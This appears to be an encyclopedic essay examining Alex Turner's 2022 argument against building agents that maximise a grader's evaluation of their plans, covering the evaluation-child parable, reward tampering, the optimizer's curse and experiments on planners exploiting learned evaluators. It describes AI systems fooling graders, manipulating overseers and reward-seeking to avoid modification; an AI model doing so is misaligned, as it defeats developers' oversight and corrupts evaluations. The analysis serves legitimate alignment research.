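# The argument against making agents maximise evaluations of their plans

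## Plans, graders and what an agent is trying to do

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Much of this work relies on evaluation: a person, a program or another AI system rates an AI's behaviour, and developers use the ratings to steer it. In November 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner published two essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, against one way of using such ratings. Turner argued that an AI built to find the plans an evaluator rates highest will look for plans that the evaluator overrates, so developers should instead build an AI that cares about what the evaluator was supposed to measure.

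Turner's argument covered AIs that aim at a human overseer's approval, the ratings of an overseer with AI assistants, or the verdict of some idealised judge. In Turner's view, a cleverer evaluator would not fix these schemes, because the fault lies in making the evaluator's verdict the goal.

In the running example, people want an AI to make as many diamonds as it can. The example comes from *diamond maximizer*, a reference entry that poses the problem of describing a program that would create about as much diamond as physics allows. The entry uses diamond because it is physically clear what counts as diamond. Another reason, given in Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, is that the example tests whether developers can get an intended goal into a machine without anyone having to work out what humans value or what future they want. In that story, the project can succeed even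 if the AI kills everyone, as long as it ends up making diamonds. So if rating plans fails as a way to get diamonds, the vagueness of human values can't be to blame. Turner and Baker expected rating plans to fail for petting dogs and for moving a single strawberry too.

### Plans, scores and errors

A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent considers before it acts and could take. The actor is the part of the system that proposes plans. The grader is any procedure that scores a plan, such as a person reading it, a neural network or a mathematical function. In the example, the score is an estimate of how many diamonds the plan would yield.

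*Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with these parts, from Meta. It watches a video, takes a goal such as cooking eggs with tomatoes, and writes out candidate plans together with the changes that each step should cause. A second model, the critic, grades each candidate by giving it a cost, where lower is better, and the system picks the plan with the lowest cost. The critic learned by comparing sensible continuations of a plan with bad examples, which were either plans with steps pasted in from an unrelated task or plans with their steps shuffled. The bad examples did not include plans designed to earn a low cost, which are the kind that matters for Turner's argument.

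Write V(p) for the number of diamonds that plan p would really yield, and G(p) for the grader's estimate. The upward error E(p) is the amount by which the grader overrates the plan, so that

G(p) = V(p) + E(p).

A plan that would yield 1,000 diamonds but is graded 1,200 has an upward error of 200, while a plan that would yield none but is graded ten million has an upward error of ten million. A search for a high grade G can increase either the diamond yield or the error, whichever is easier.

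An adversarial input is a plan that gets its high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader. The term comes from work on image classifiers. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) show a mosaic of coloured blocks that they adjusted until a standard classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99, although it looks nothing like an animal. They call a plan adversarial when the planner's own model predicts that the plan will reach the goal, but it fails.

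Argmax is the operation of choosing the highest-scoring option out of all those possible. An agent with ten available actions at each of twenty steps has 10<sup>20</sup> plans to choose from, and a real agent has far more. Theorists like argmax as an idealisation because adding an option seems harmless, since the agent can ignore a new plan that is no better than the old ones. Turner and Baker answered that this holds for everyday plans but fails once the set includes plans that trick the grader. Their first essay attacks both argmax over all plans and the aim of getting high grades, but these faults are separable, because the first concerns how widely the agent searches and the second concerns what it is searching for.

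No real planner checks every plan, so researchers need a way to measure how strongly a partial search favours plans the grader rates highly. A common choice is KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If Q gives the probability of each plan before the grader has any influence and P the probability afterwards, the divergence of P from Q is the sum over all plans of P × log(P/Q). If a thousand plans start out equally likely, a search that always returns the top-rated one has a divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9 in natural logarithms. A search that picks at random from the top hundred has a divergence of about 2.3, and one that ignores the grader has a divergence of zero.

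### Training, planning and aiming

A grader can enter an agent's life in quite different ways, and most misreadings of Turner's argument come from mixing them up.

Developers can use a grader to train an agent, for example by giving it a reward of +1 when it touches a diamond. The learning algorithm then changes the network so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely. The grade shapes the agent, but the agent need not pursue the grade or even represent it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) makes the same point about language models, which can consistently earn high reward without any internal concept of reward. It also describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, with neither the reward nor the coin as its target. Turner does not object to using graders in training,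 and hopes to use them to produce agents that care about diamonds.

An agent can also use a grader while it plans. Turner's example is a person who thinks of five things to do with a brother that day and chooses the one that sounds the most fun. Part of the person's mind acts as the grader by rating the five plans, and the person may even revise a plan to make it feel better. The person's goal is still to have a good day out, not to get a high rating.

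An agent is a grader-optimiser only when a high grade is its main or only aim. The person with the brother would become one if their sole goal were to find and carry out the plan that they would rate as the most fun. Readers of the first essay had trouble with this, and on 26 December 2022 Turner clarified that "grader optimization" meant the case where the grader's output is "the main / only quantity being optimized by the actor", not any optimisation that includes a grader.

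A test case pulls the two people apart. Offer each of them a plan that would be dull to live through but that has some quirk which makes it sound wonderful to anyone who rates it, and tell them about the quirk. The person who wants fun turns the plan down. The person who wants a high fun-rating takes it, since it delivers exactly what they want. (Turner and Baker's parable of a mother and her child rests on the same contrast.)

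The distinction is harder to draw for machines. The planner that Tian and colleagues studied draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. It optimises only predicted cost, so it is a small grader-optimiser under the literal wording of the clarification, even though nobody would say it has motives. The Meta system is more like the person with five plans, because its candidates can come from a model that learned from videos of people doing things, and the critic only chooses among them. People disagree about whether the definition picks out a real class of agents.

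Choosing among plans and searching for high scores produce measurably different results. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested one fixed predictor for a simulated robot in a maze on two sorts of candidate from the same 300 starting states. Some were action sequences recorded in the training data, and the others were the winners of a long search for actions that the predictor would score well. They ran every candidate and compared the outcome with the prediction. The average upward error, which they call optimism, was 1.9 for the recorded actions and 17.4 for the searched ones. The predictor picked the best of eight recorded candidates 27% of the time, about twice the rate of chance, but did no better than chance with eight searched candidates.

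So the grader was informative about plans that came from elsewhere but useless for distinguishing between plans that a search had optimised for its score. Even so, the searched actions that the predictor selected ended nearer the goal than the recorded ones it selected, because the recorded ones came from similar starting points with no regard to where the robot had to go. A plan can be fairly good even when the grader greatly overrates it, so the error alone does not establish Turner's argument.

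### Errors without tampering

This argument can sound like the familiar worry that a clever machine will break into its own scoring device. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) make that worry precise in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They define reward tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward, which can happen through the program that computes the reward or through the information that reaches the program. They explicitly exclude "gaming", where an agent collects unintended reward from a process it has left alone.

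In their running example, which also involves diamonds, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The agent tampers with the reward function if it rewrites the program that calculates the reward so that rocks count in its favour, and it tampers with the input if it feeds that program a false picture of the grid.

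Everitt and colleagues analyse a known remedy for the first of these, in which the agent judges every possible future by its current reward function. If the agent considers rewriting the program, it scores the resulting future by the number of diamonds in the goal area, as its current function specifies. The rewrite adds no diamonds, so the plan gets no extra credit and the agent has no incentive to tamper with the function.

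The incentive that worried Turner remains, because an agent that judges futures by its present function can still search for futures that the function overrates, without changing it. Turner stressed this and added that the grader need not physically exist. For example, the rule could be to score each plan by the rating that Albert Einstein would give it after some thought. The agent cannot influence Einstein, who is dead, but it would still do best by finding plans that he would have overrated.

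Tian and colleagues' planner shows the effect without any tampering. Its grader combines a learned world model, a network that predicts the result of a sequence of actions, with a measure of how far that result is from the goal. The planner can't alter either part and can only test actions in the model. On a task that involves steering through a door between two rooms, its plans worked on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds of search and on 39% after 30, while the predicted distance from the goal kept falling. The planner had found a flaw caused by the training data, in which some position labels disagreed with the pictures.

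### The argument in premises

The argument runs as follows. (1) An agent's main or only aim is to get a high score for its plan from a grader. (2) The agent can search a very large range of plans well. (3) Any grader that people can build overrates some plans in that range, some so badly that they outscore every plan that would make a lot of diamonds. (4) The agent's aim gives it no reason to avoid a score that comes from error. (5) So the agent will tend to find and carry out a plan that scores very highly but makes few diamonds. (6) An agent can instead plan competently with diamonds as its aim, and such an agent does not fail in the same way or as badly. (7) Therefore developers should not try to build agents that fit (1).

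Claim (4), that the agent's aim gives it no reason to avoid errors, almost follows from the definition of a grader-optimiser. The claim is conceptual, so thought experiments are the right way to assess it.

The argument depends much more on how bad the grader's errors are (3). Every practical grader almost certainly overrates something, but it is a stronger claim that the overrated plans score higher than the good ones. Whether they do depends on how large the errors can get compared with the real differences between plans. Relevant evidence comes from the mathematics of selection, including a result known as the optimizer's curse, and from experiments that search against learned evaluators. Turner's personal estimate was a chance of about 95% that developers will fail to train a grader that is secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% even if the grader is reasonably smarter.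 Turner also accepted that the claim does not hold for every possible grader. A grader that gives 1 to a single exact way of sitting on a chair and chewing gum, and 0 to everything else, has no flaw to exploit, but whoever writes it must already know the plan. Turner's considered claim covers only results that the designers could not have specified step by step.

The agent also has to search well enough to find the grader's bad errors (2), and the experimental evidence on this is mixed. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on 8% or fewer, including two where it failed on none. The planners were simple and had a fixed budget, so the six good results are weak evidence of what a far more capable searcher would find.

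The argument doesn't settle whether any real agent has a high grade as its main aim. Turner was criticising a design that people might choose on purpose, but training could also produce such an agent by accident, and tests on language models bear on that. Højmark and colleagues changed what versions of OpenAI's o3 model believed their grader rewarded. Later versions from a training run without safety training followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely than earlier ones. This doesn't show that a high grade was the models' main aim, because the study's definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that pleases its grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

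The recommendation also depends on the remaining premise, that there is an alternative (6). Without it, a reader could accept every other premise and still conclude that grader-optimisers are the least bad option. This premise has the least evidence behind it. Its support consists of worked descriptions of how an agent might have diamonds as its aim, the observation that people mostly seem to plan without trying to maximise their own ratings of their plans, and a long argument over whether an agent with slightly wrong values would seek out the errors in them as a grader-optimiser does with its grader.

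## The thought experiments against maximising a grade

Everitt and colleagues analysed a remedy for tampering in which an agent judges futures by its current reward function. The idea goes back at least to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey argued that an agent whose goal is to maximise reward does not share any human goal, so it will often act against what people want.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski later used a box to explain the problem. Suppose designers put the calculation of how good things are into a box, which sends the agent a reward. A capable agent predicts what the box will send, realises it could alter the box to send more, and does so. In Dewey's solution, the agent uses the present box to evaluate each future it imagines, so it gains nothing by altering the box.

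In symbols, let h be a possible history of everything the agent does and observes. A reward-maximiser wants the rewards recorded in h to add up to as much as possible, so a history full of forged rewards is excellent. The repaired agent maximises the expected value of U(h), where U is a utility function, a rule that gives each history a number for how good it is. Dewey also covered the case where nobody can write U down. What Dewey called a value learner starts with many candidate functions and a rule for how likely each one is, given the evidence in h. It scores a history by the weighted sum

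Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

over all the candidates. If the evidence makes it 80% likely that people want diamonds and 20% likely that they want rubies, a history with ten diamonds and five rubies scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.

But the weighted sum is still one fixed rule, and a wide search can look for histories that it overrates. If the rule treats what people say as evidence, for example, the agent might score well by persuading people to say they want gravel. In the second of the 2022 essays, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner quoted Demski's account of the repair and replied that it leaves the main fault in place. The child who goes wrong in Turner and Baker's parable already uses the box to judge futures directly.

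### A mother and two children

Turner and Baker imagine a mother whose son messes about at school. She wants him to take his education seriously and have a good life, and she has two unrealistic options. She can make him care very strongly about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, which produces "evaluation-child". Or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well, which produces "value-child".

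Evaluation-child plans each day by consulting a mental model of his mother. The model predicts how a plan would turn out and adds a rating for hard work to a rating for good behaviour. He picks the plan with the highest total. Value-child rejects plans that he expects would leave him slacking. Both mothers relax at first, because the two boys' days look much the same.

As evaluation-child gets to know his mother better, his model of her comes to include her crush on his gym teacher. Without realising it, she rates plans that involve the teacher slightly higher than she should. So he spends a bit more time near the teacher and a bit less time working.

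Later he deliberately studies the model, much as a programmer would read someone else's code. He finds that if he writes a strange row of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns ten million, compared with 8 or 9 for a good day at school. Since he only wants a high rating, he does this. Value-child has grown just as clever but still does his homework.

Turner and Baker then extend the story to superintelligence. Evaluation-child could now find an argument so persuasive that the model returns the largest number it can. He could also build and release another AI to persuade the model. If building that AI takes fewer steps than finding the argument himself, more of the plan is free to vary, so far more of the top-rated plans involve building the AI. He would then probably release a dangerous AI even if he picked at random among the top-rated plans.

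The boy never has to fool his real mother, because he only has to find flaws in his model of her. The story is a good argument that someone who wants a high rating has no reason to avoid a mistakenly high one. It can't show that a blackboard trick exists for real graders, since Turner and Baker wrote the trick into the story.

Readers also had doubts about value-child, the boy who cares about hard work. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing participant in alignment debates, asked how the mother is supposed to make her son care about it. Turner replied that some people do care about hard work for its own sake, so such minds are possible, and the parable requires nothing more. That is a fair answer when comparing two finished minds, but developers still wouldn't know how to make one. Another commenter complained that the story describes evaluation-child in fine detail and value-child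 hardly at all. A child who learns to care about hard work has to extend the idea to new situations, and two children could extend it differently while both fitting everything their mother taught them. Turner later wrote out value-child's thinking at length, and accepted that the boy could still make serious mistakes, but claimed that he doesn't look for them.

### Pink diamonds and white diamonds

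Turner distinguishes evaluation-child from an agent whose goal is only slightly wrong, as any goal that people give a machine probably will be. Turner asks readers to imagine two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink diamonds and the other white. If both became superintelligent, both would make diamonds, although neither has exactly the goal "diamonds". Turner expects the person who prefers white diamonds to make diamonds, but expects an AI that wants high evaluations of diamond plans not to. The AI might make some diamonds if that helped its grade, but it would stop once it found something that graded better.

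In Turner's view, an agent that wants diamond evaluations isn't even close to wanting diamonds, and its failure to care about diamonds is no more surprising than that of an agent made to care about cows. Turner therefore finds the obvious explanation, that the fanatics' goals are closer to the target, too quick. Turner also resists attributing the whole problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

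The cow example overstates the case because cows carry no information about diamonds, whereas the grade and the true yield of ordinary plans can rise and fall together. Liu and colleagues' maze predictor was informative about recorded actions but useless for choosing between searched ones. So how closely a grade matches what it is meant to measure depends on where the plans come from.

The fanatics are also an example that favours the argument, because someone who is picky about colour still only wants diamonds. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that an agent might instead learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, and fill the universe with quartz. So the example usefully shows that a goal can be imperfect without being disastrous, but it doesn't show that most imperfect goals are like that. The other half of the comparison, where the AI makes no diamonds, already assumes that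 the grader's worst errors give some bad plan a higher score than every good plan.

### Paying for both sides of a fight

Turner also appeals to the non-adversarial principle, a rule from earlier alignment writing that designers should never run a computation aimed at hurting them. The usual illustration is a toaster with a heating element and a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast, which nobody would build. In a system with a grade-seeking actor, the actor looks for ways to trick the grader while the grader tries to catch it. Even if the grader catches every trick, the designers have spent resources on both the tricks and the defence against them.

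Turner thinks that argmax over all plans has the same defect. A person who wanted the highest-rated of all possible plans would have to consider the most frightening and manipulative ideas imaginable, and avoid rating any of them unusually highly. A sensible person would stop searching there and think about something else. Dai had worried that an AI that doesn't at least approximate argmax would lose a fair competition against one that does. Turner thinks this is backwards, because the argmax agent spends effort searching and then more effort defending itself against what it finds.

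A grader-optimiser is less clearly in conflict with itself. Turner's example is Bill, who lies on his bed wanting only to believe that he has acquired real diamonds, and studies neuroscience to get better at deluding himself. Shah saw nothing incoherent in Bill's goal. If an agent wants only a high grade and does not care whether the grade is correct, fooling the grader serves its interests.

A defender of Turner's argument conceded this point and argued that the conflict lies with the designers instead. Designers who run such a system as intended should expect one program to search another's code for ways to crash it or take it over. They don't expect this of an agent that wants diamonds and is trying to avoid its own mistakes. This version is more convincing, but it turns the principle into engineering advice, which engineers can reasonably ignore if every other design has worse problems.

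People also run adversarial evaluations that work tolerably well. Dai's example was charitable funders, who receive proposals that applicants have written to impress them and sometimes to deceive them. Funders respond by trying to make their process harder to fool, not by giving up on grant-making. Turner answered that funders can't avoid people who want status and power, whereas someone designing a system from scratch doesn't have to put such people in it. Funders also deal with human applicants, who can't work out a funder's exact decision procedure and search it for errors.

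### Picking five flowers

Turner and Baker think a grader for a simple task wouldn't be much easier to make safe than one for human values, which would mean that the complexity of human values isn't the main difficulty. Besides diamonds, dogs and strawberries, their simple tasks include planting flowers and playing tic-tac-toe. They expect a superintelligent actor with a large range of real-world plans to exploit the grader in every case.

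Suppose a person grades whether an AI has picked five flowers. The person knows what a flower is and can count to five. But an AI that wants a good grade can get it with a plan that has nothing to do with flowers, if the plan misleads the person well enough. Turner and Baker infer that making an AI maximise a grade creates a large difficulty of its own, whatever the goal.

In tic-tac-toe, a program that reads the nine squares and reports who has won makes no errors, so an actor that can only choose squares has nothing to exploit. Exploitable errors appear when the actor can do anything it likes in the real world and a person judges the result. Turner made a similar comparison with the video game Dota 2. A position in the game is unlikely to upset a grader enough to get an absurd score, but in real life an agent could play on the grader's insecurities and memories. The problem therefore comes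 from the actor's freedom of action, and it applies to modest goals as much as grand ones.

This counts against graders in open-ended settings. It would also count in favour of value-executing agents if developers could instil a love of flowers more easily than secure a grader for flowers, but none of these examples gives evidence about how hard it would be to instil that love.

### Five thousand years of thought

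The first essay's most generous version of the grader is a group of "amplified" humans, who have far more time and help than anyone has today. They spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce in the next hundred years, and the plan's score is whatever they would write down at the end. As in the example of Einstein's ratings, the grader need not exist.

Turner and Baker start from the fact that the group has to study a plan before scoring it. If each plan consists of 1,000 yes-or-no choices, there are about 10<sup>301</sup> plans. Because people can be manipulated, Turner and Baker argue, some plan will impair the mind of everyone who studies it, and the group will stop early and write down a huge number. An agent that wants the highest possible score will choose that plan.

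The case for thinking such a sequence exists is that people fall for scams and join cults after hearing arguments far less carefully chosen than these. The size of the set doesn't guarantee it, just as the infinite set of even numbers contains no odd ones. We can only guess whether any sequence could defeat a whole group with thousands of years and good tools.

Dai replied that a careful evaluator would put off looking at the plan. Dai would spend the first 4,999 years slowly upgrading both the evaluator and its AI helpers. If it still wasn't clear that the plan was safe to evaluate, Dai would return an error code without ever looking at it. Turner responded that unless the whole procedure amounts to a perfectly robust function from plans to grades, the agent will get past it.

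Dai's procedure is an improvement. For 4,999 years nobody in the group has read the plan, so nothing in it can affect them, and they may end up much harder to fool than anyone alive. A plan they refuse to read can't get through either. But they must read some plans or the agent has nothing to do, and the agent picks the plan they score highest. Suppose the upgraded group wrongly passes only one dangerous plan in 10<sup>15</sup>. If the search covers 10<sup>20</sup> dangerous plans, 100,000 get through, and the agent will choose a dangerous plan if even one of them outscores the honest plans.

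The procedure would be safe if the group could identify a class of plans that contains no traps and reject all others. Turner and Baker had already considered a grader that gives the lowest possible score to anything suspicious. They regarded this as equivalent to writing an adequate scoring rule for every plan, which they think people will fail to do. Dai hoped eventually to understand correct reasoning well enough to say which thoughts and plans are dangerous to think about. That understanding would help any capable agent, including one that cares about diamonds.

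Replacing the people with a program changes how the agent can exploit the evaluation. Turner and Baker consider a program that predicts the world 100 years ahead and counts the diamonds in it. The agent might arrange for lots of diamonds to exist only on that date, choose a plan whose effects the program mispredicts, or find something the program wrongly counts as diamond.

They also consider an agent with a humanlike concept of diamonds and a learned drive that responds more strongly the more diamonds a plan seems to offer. This is close to what Turner wants a value-executing agent to have. But if the agent searches all possible plans for the one that activates the drive most strongly, they expect it to choose a plan for objects that trigger the concept without being diamonds. So Turner's alternative also depends on the agent not searching in this way.

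### Raising the grader along with the actor

An actor that keeps improving may learn to exploit a fixed grader, but developers could improve the grader too. They would need to make sure that the actor can't exploit the grader at any stage. This seems feasible because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as in sudoku.

Turner answers that checking is easier only when the other party is trying to solve the problem. If the actor knows how the grader works and wants only a high rating, a purely honest plan is probably not its best option. Turner doubts that a human-level grader is safe from a human-level actor. He sees no reason for this to improve as both get smarter, since a smarter actor also understands the grader better.

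This shows that a grader isn't reliable just because checking a plan is easier than producing one, but it doesn't show that the actor will always fool the grader. That depends on whether the grader's errors shrink faster than the actor gets better at finding them, which no thought experiment can settle.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI took a similarly gloomy view of "helper" systems, which developers use to train or check a main AI system. They expected the helpers to be vulnerable, and gave subjective ratings of how able and how motivated the main system would be to exploit them:

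| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, where AI helps people judge AI | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of example behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation of people who have AI help, repeated in rounds | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

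Incentive matters a great deal in these ratings, as it does for Turner. The approach most able to exploit its helper gets a lower risk rating than two approaches with less ability and more incentive. But reinforcement learning on a reward model uses a grader in training, a use of graders that Turner accepts and hopes to rely on. If an exploitable helper can spoil training, it can also spoil an attempt to teach an agent to care about diamonds.

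Turner also doubted other repairs. One commenter proposed an ensemble of differently trained graders, so that the actor would need plans that they all rated similarly and well. Turner objected that the actor would still be trying to trick all of them, and the commenter suspected that a superintelligence would succeed. Another idea is to penalise the actor for thinking about the grader's weaknesses. Developers would then have to read the actor's thoughts, and the actor might fool whatever read them. Turner and Baker were also sceptical of schemes that weaken the search, such as quantilisation, which picks at random from the better-rated plans.

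Turner put the chance of failure at about 95% for a grader facing an equally intelligent actor and about 90% for a reasonably smarter grader, but gave no calculation for either estimate. Turner added that developers would be unwise to try to train a secure grader even if they could, because other designs don't need one.

### A grader with nothing to exploit

The chewing-gum grader, which accepts only one pre-written plan, came from a reader who thought Turner's argument proved too much. Turner accepted the point and said Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had made a similar one a few months earlier.

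Turner then narrowed the claim to argmax agents that act in the real world and have to find plans their designers could not have specified. Picking five flowers still counts as an example because, although people can pick flowers, they can't write out in advance every movement a robot would need to make in a particular meadow.

Turner also grants that safe scoring functions for open-ended tasks exist mathematically, and claims only that people won't find them. Some tasks fall between these and following a plan written out by hand. A program that checks mathematical proofs line by line can accept a proof that nobody knew how to write, and its short list of rules leaves an actor little to exploit. Turner's wording excludes this case by requiring plans that operate in the real world. That's reasonable, since there is no comparable list of rules for checking whether a plan will make diamonds.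 But it means the argument is weaker wherever developers can turn part of a task into something a program can check exactly.

### Schemes that Turner would give up

In *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, Turner asks researchers to abandon every scheme that motivates an agent to get high outputs from a grader. The list includes:

- approval-directed agents, which take whichever action an overseer would rate highest, if they have a rich range of actions (Turner thinks that three paragraphs of English is rich enough);
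- approval-based amplification, in which the overseer has AI assistance, if the trained agent's final aim is that overseer's rating;
- indirect normativity, in which the AI defers to an idealised judge, such as a simulation of what humanity would want after more knowledge and reflection, if the AI's aim is a high rating from that judge;
- schemes with a "reporter", a system that translates what an AI knows into honest answers, if the AI's aim is for the reporter to say that a diamond is still in its room.

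Turner would also give up any scheme in which developers have to judge adequately every plan that the AI could come up with.

Most of these entries depend on what the agent is aiming at. For instance, an AI could work out which program an altruistic and superintelligent branch of humanity would recommend, run that program and shut itself off. Turner doesn't count this as grader-optimisation, but gives it no real chance of working in time. Very small sets of actions are also mostly exempt, because they leave little room for traps.

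Amplification and debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, can still serve as training methods. Shah thought that most agents trained with them in the near to medium term would have direct goals rather than wanting high ratings. Turner agreed that such training would produce direct goals, and saw this as another reason not to spend years of research on making graders impossible to exploit.

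## The mathematics of picking the highest-rated plan

Turner and Baker regard evaluation-child's behaviour as an extreme case of the optimizer's curse, a statistical effect that occurs even when nobody is trying to fool anyone. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The optimizer's curse*, a paper for analysts who estimate the value of several business options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. On average, the recommended option turns out worse than its estimate, even if the analysts have no tendency to overestimate.

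### Why the winner disappoints

An unbiased grader is one whose errors average zero for every plan. Let w be the plan with the highest score and b the plan that is really best. Plan w scores at least as high as b, or b would have won. The score of b is on average equal to its true value, and no plan has a higher true value than b. With G for the score and V for the true value, as before,

average G(w) ≥ average G(b) = V(b) ≥ average V(w).

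On average, the highest-rated plan's score is at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if evaluation errors ever change which plan is rated highest.

The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth exactly zero. The estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks the highest-rated option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. With 30 options the expected shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

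The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the best option is then more likely to get the highest rating. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, although the best option gets the highest rating 73% of the time.

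The optimiser's curse affects anyone who chooses by imperfect estimates, including value-child and an agent that wants only diamonds, so it is not enough to show that grader-optimisers are worse. Turner and Baker accept that the curse is usually mild. For example, someone choosing between three research projects may pick the wrong one because they judged one of them while in a bad mood, but the mistake wouldn't be fatal.

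### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as evidence about a plan's value rather than as the value itself. The decision-maker starts with a prior (a probability distribution for the plans' true values before any scoring) and a description of how large the scoring errors tend to be. Bayes' rule combines these with the scores to give each plan a posterior mean, which is its average true value given the scores. The decision-maker then picks the plan with the highest posterior mean.

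If the true values are normal with mean m and variance s², and the errors are normal with variance r², then

posterior mean = m + [s² / (s² + r²)] × (score − m).

With m = 0 and equal variances, a score of 4 becomes 2. This adjustment removes the disappointment because the posterior means are right on average for any given set of scores. The scores alone determine which plan wins, so learning that a plan has won is no reason to lower its estimate further.

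In this simple case the correction halves every score, so the agent has a more realistic expectation but still picks the same plan. The correction can change the choice only when the grader's scores are more accurate for some plans than for others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box had an exact label of 50. The other nine had labels that could be wrong by up to about 20 coins, and the highest of these was 60. Each of the nine held 45 coins, so someone who discounted the uncertain labels and took the box labelled 50 would have done best.

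The remedy depends on the right prior and the right error variances. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the agent believes that all errors do too. In fact, the grader judges one kind of plan badly, with errors ten times as large, and one plan in 100 is of this kind. When a plan scores 20, the agent corrects the score to 10. But almost all plans that score 20 are of the badly judged kind, so the agent should divide the score by 101, which gives about 0.2. Only about one plan in 4,300 scores above 20, so an agent that looks at ten plans will rarely find one, but an agent that looks at a million will find hundreds and choose one of them.

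Another reader complained that the corrected estimates are just a new set of estimates with the same problem. This complaint has merit only if the prior or the variances are wrong, because a wide search will then favour the plans that the correction marks down too little.

A bad prior can also make an agent too sceptical. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) studies online experiments in which a company uses the same data to choose a product change and to estimate its benefit. In simulations from the 2026 version of the paper, a Bayesian estimate with the right prior was optimal. That estimate got worse as the true average benefit moved away from zero, the value the prior assumed, because it marked down real gains too heavily.

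### One bad plan in a million

Suppose that each plan's true value and error are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the plan's score is their sum. The best-scoring of 10 plans has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. Its true value is half its score on average because the value and the error have the same distribution. The best-scoring of 1,000 plans has an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3.

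The grader overrates the second winner by more than the first, but the wider search doubles what the agent gets. With a perfect grader, the agent would have chosen a plan worth about 3.2 from the same thousand, so it loses less than a third of the possible gain to the grader's errors. Even if the errors were ten times as large, the winner of 1,000 would be worth about 0.3, still better than a plan picked at random.

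Now suppose one plan in a million is a trap that is worthless but scores 100. No ordinary plan scores close to 100, so the agent picks a trap whenever its search includes one. If it searches N plans, the chance that it picks a trap is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>N</sup>.

| Plans searched | Winner's score without traps | Winner's worth without traps | Chance of picking a trap | Winner's worth with traps |
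|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.001% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 9.5% | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 63% | 1.3 |
| 10,000,000 | 7.5 | 3.7 | over 99.99% | under 0.001 |

With traps, the agent does best when it searches around 50,000 plans, and searching more gives worse results. If a trap were worth −1,000 instead of 0, the agent would still gain about 1.3 on average from searching 1,000 plans but lose about 7 from searching 10,000.

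The optimizer's curse occurs in every row of the table but does no damage in most of them. It does damage only when some errors are large enough to raise a plan's rating above those of all honest plans, and the search is broad enough to find such a plan. Turner's argument includes both conditions, in its claims about the grader's worst errors and the agent's ability to search.

Ordinary testing would show almost no sign of the traps. They lower the correlation between score and true value from 0.707 to 0.705, and a tester who checked 10,000 random plans would have a 1% chance of seeing one. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about best-of-N selection, in which a system draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. If two graders are equally informative except in the top fraction δ of their rankings, the average true value of the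 candidates they select can differ by at most N × δ times the gap between the best and worst possible values. If one plan in a million is a trap and the system draws 1,000 plans, this limit is 0.1% of the gap.

This is reassuring about small searches, but it also means that good results from searching 1,000 plans are almost no evidence about how a search of ten million will turn out. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of candidates tested.

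### Light and heavy tails

Real errors come in all sizes, so it matters how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e<sup>−cx</sup> for every positive c, and a light tail otherwise. Normal distributions have light tails. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) showed how much this difference matters.

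If value and error are both standard normal, the probability density of an amount x is proportional to e<sup>−x²/2</sup>. A plan that scores 100 could have a value of 50 and an error of 50, which has a relative density of e<sup>−2500</sup>, or a value of 0 and an error of 100, which has a relative density of e<sup>−5000</sup>. Both are extremely unlikely, but the even split is far more likely than the other, so a plan with a very high score tends to have a high true value.

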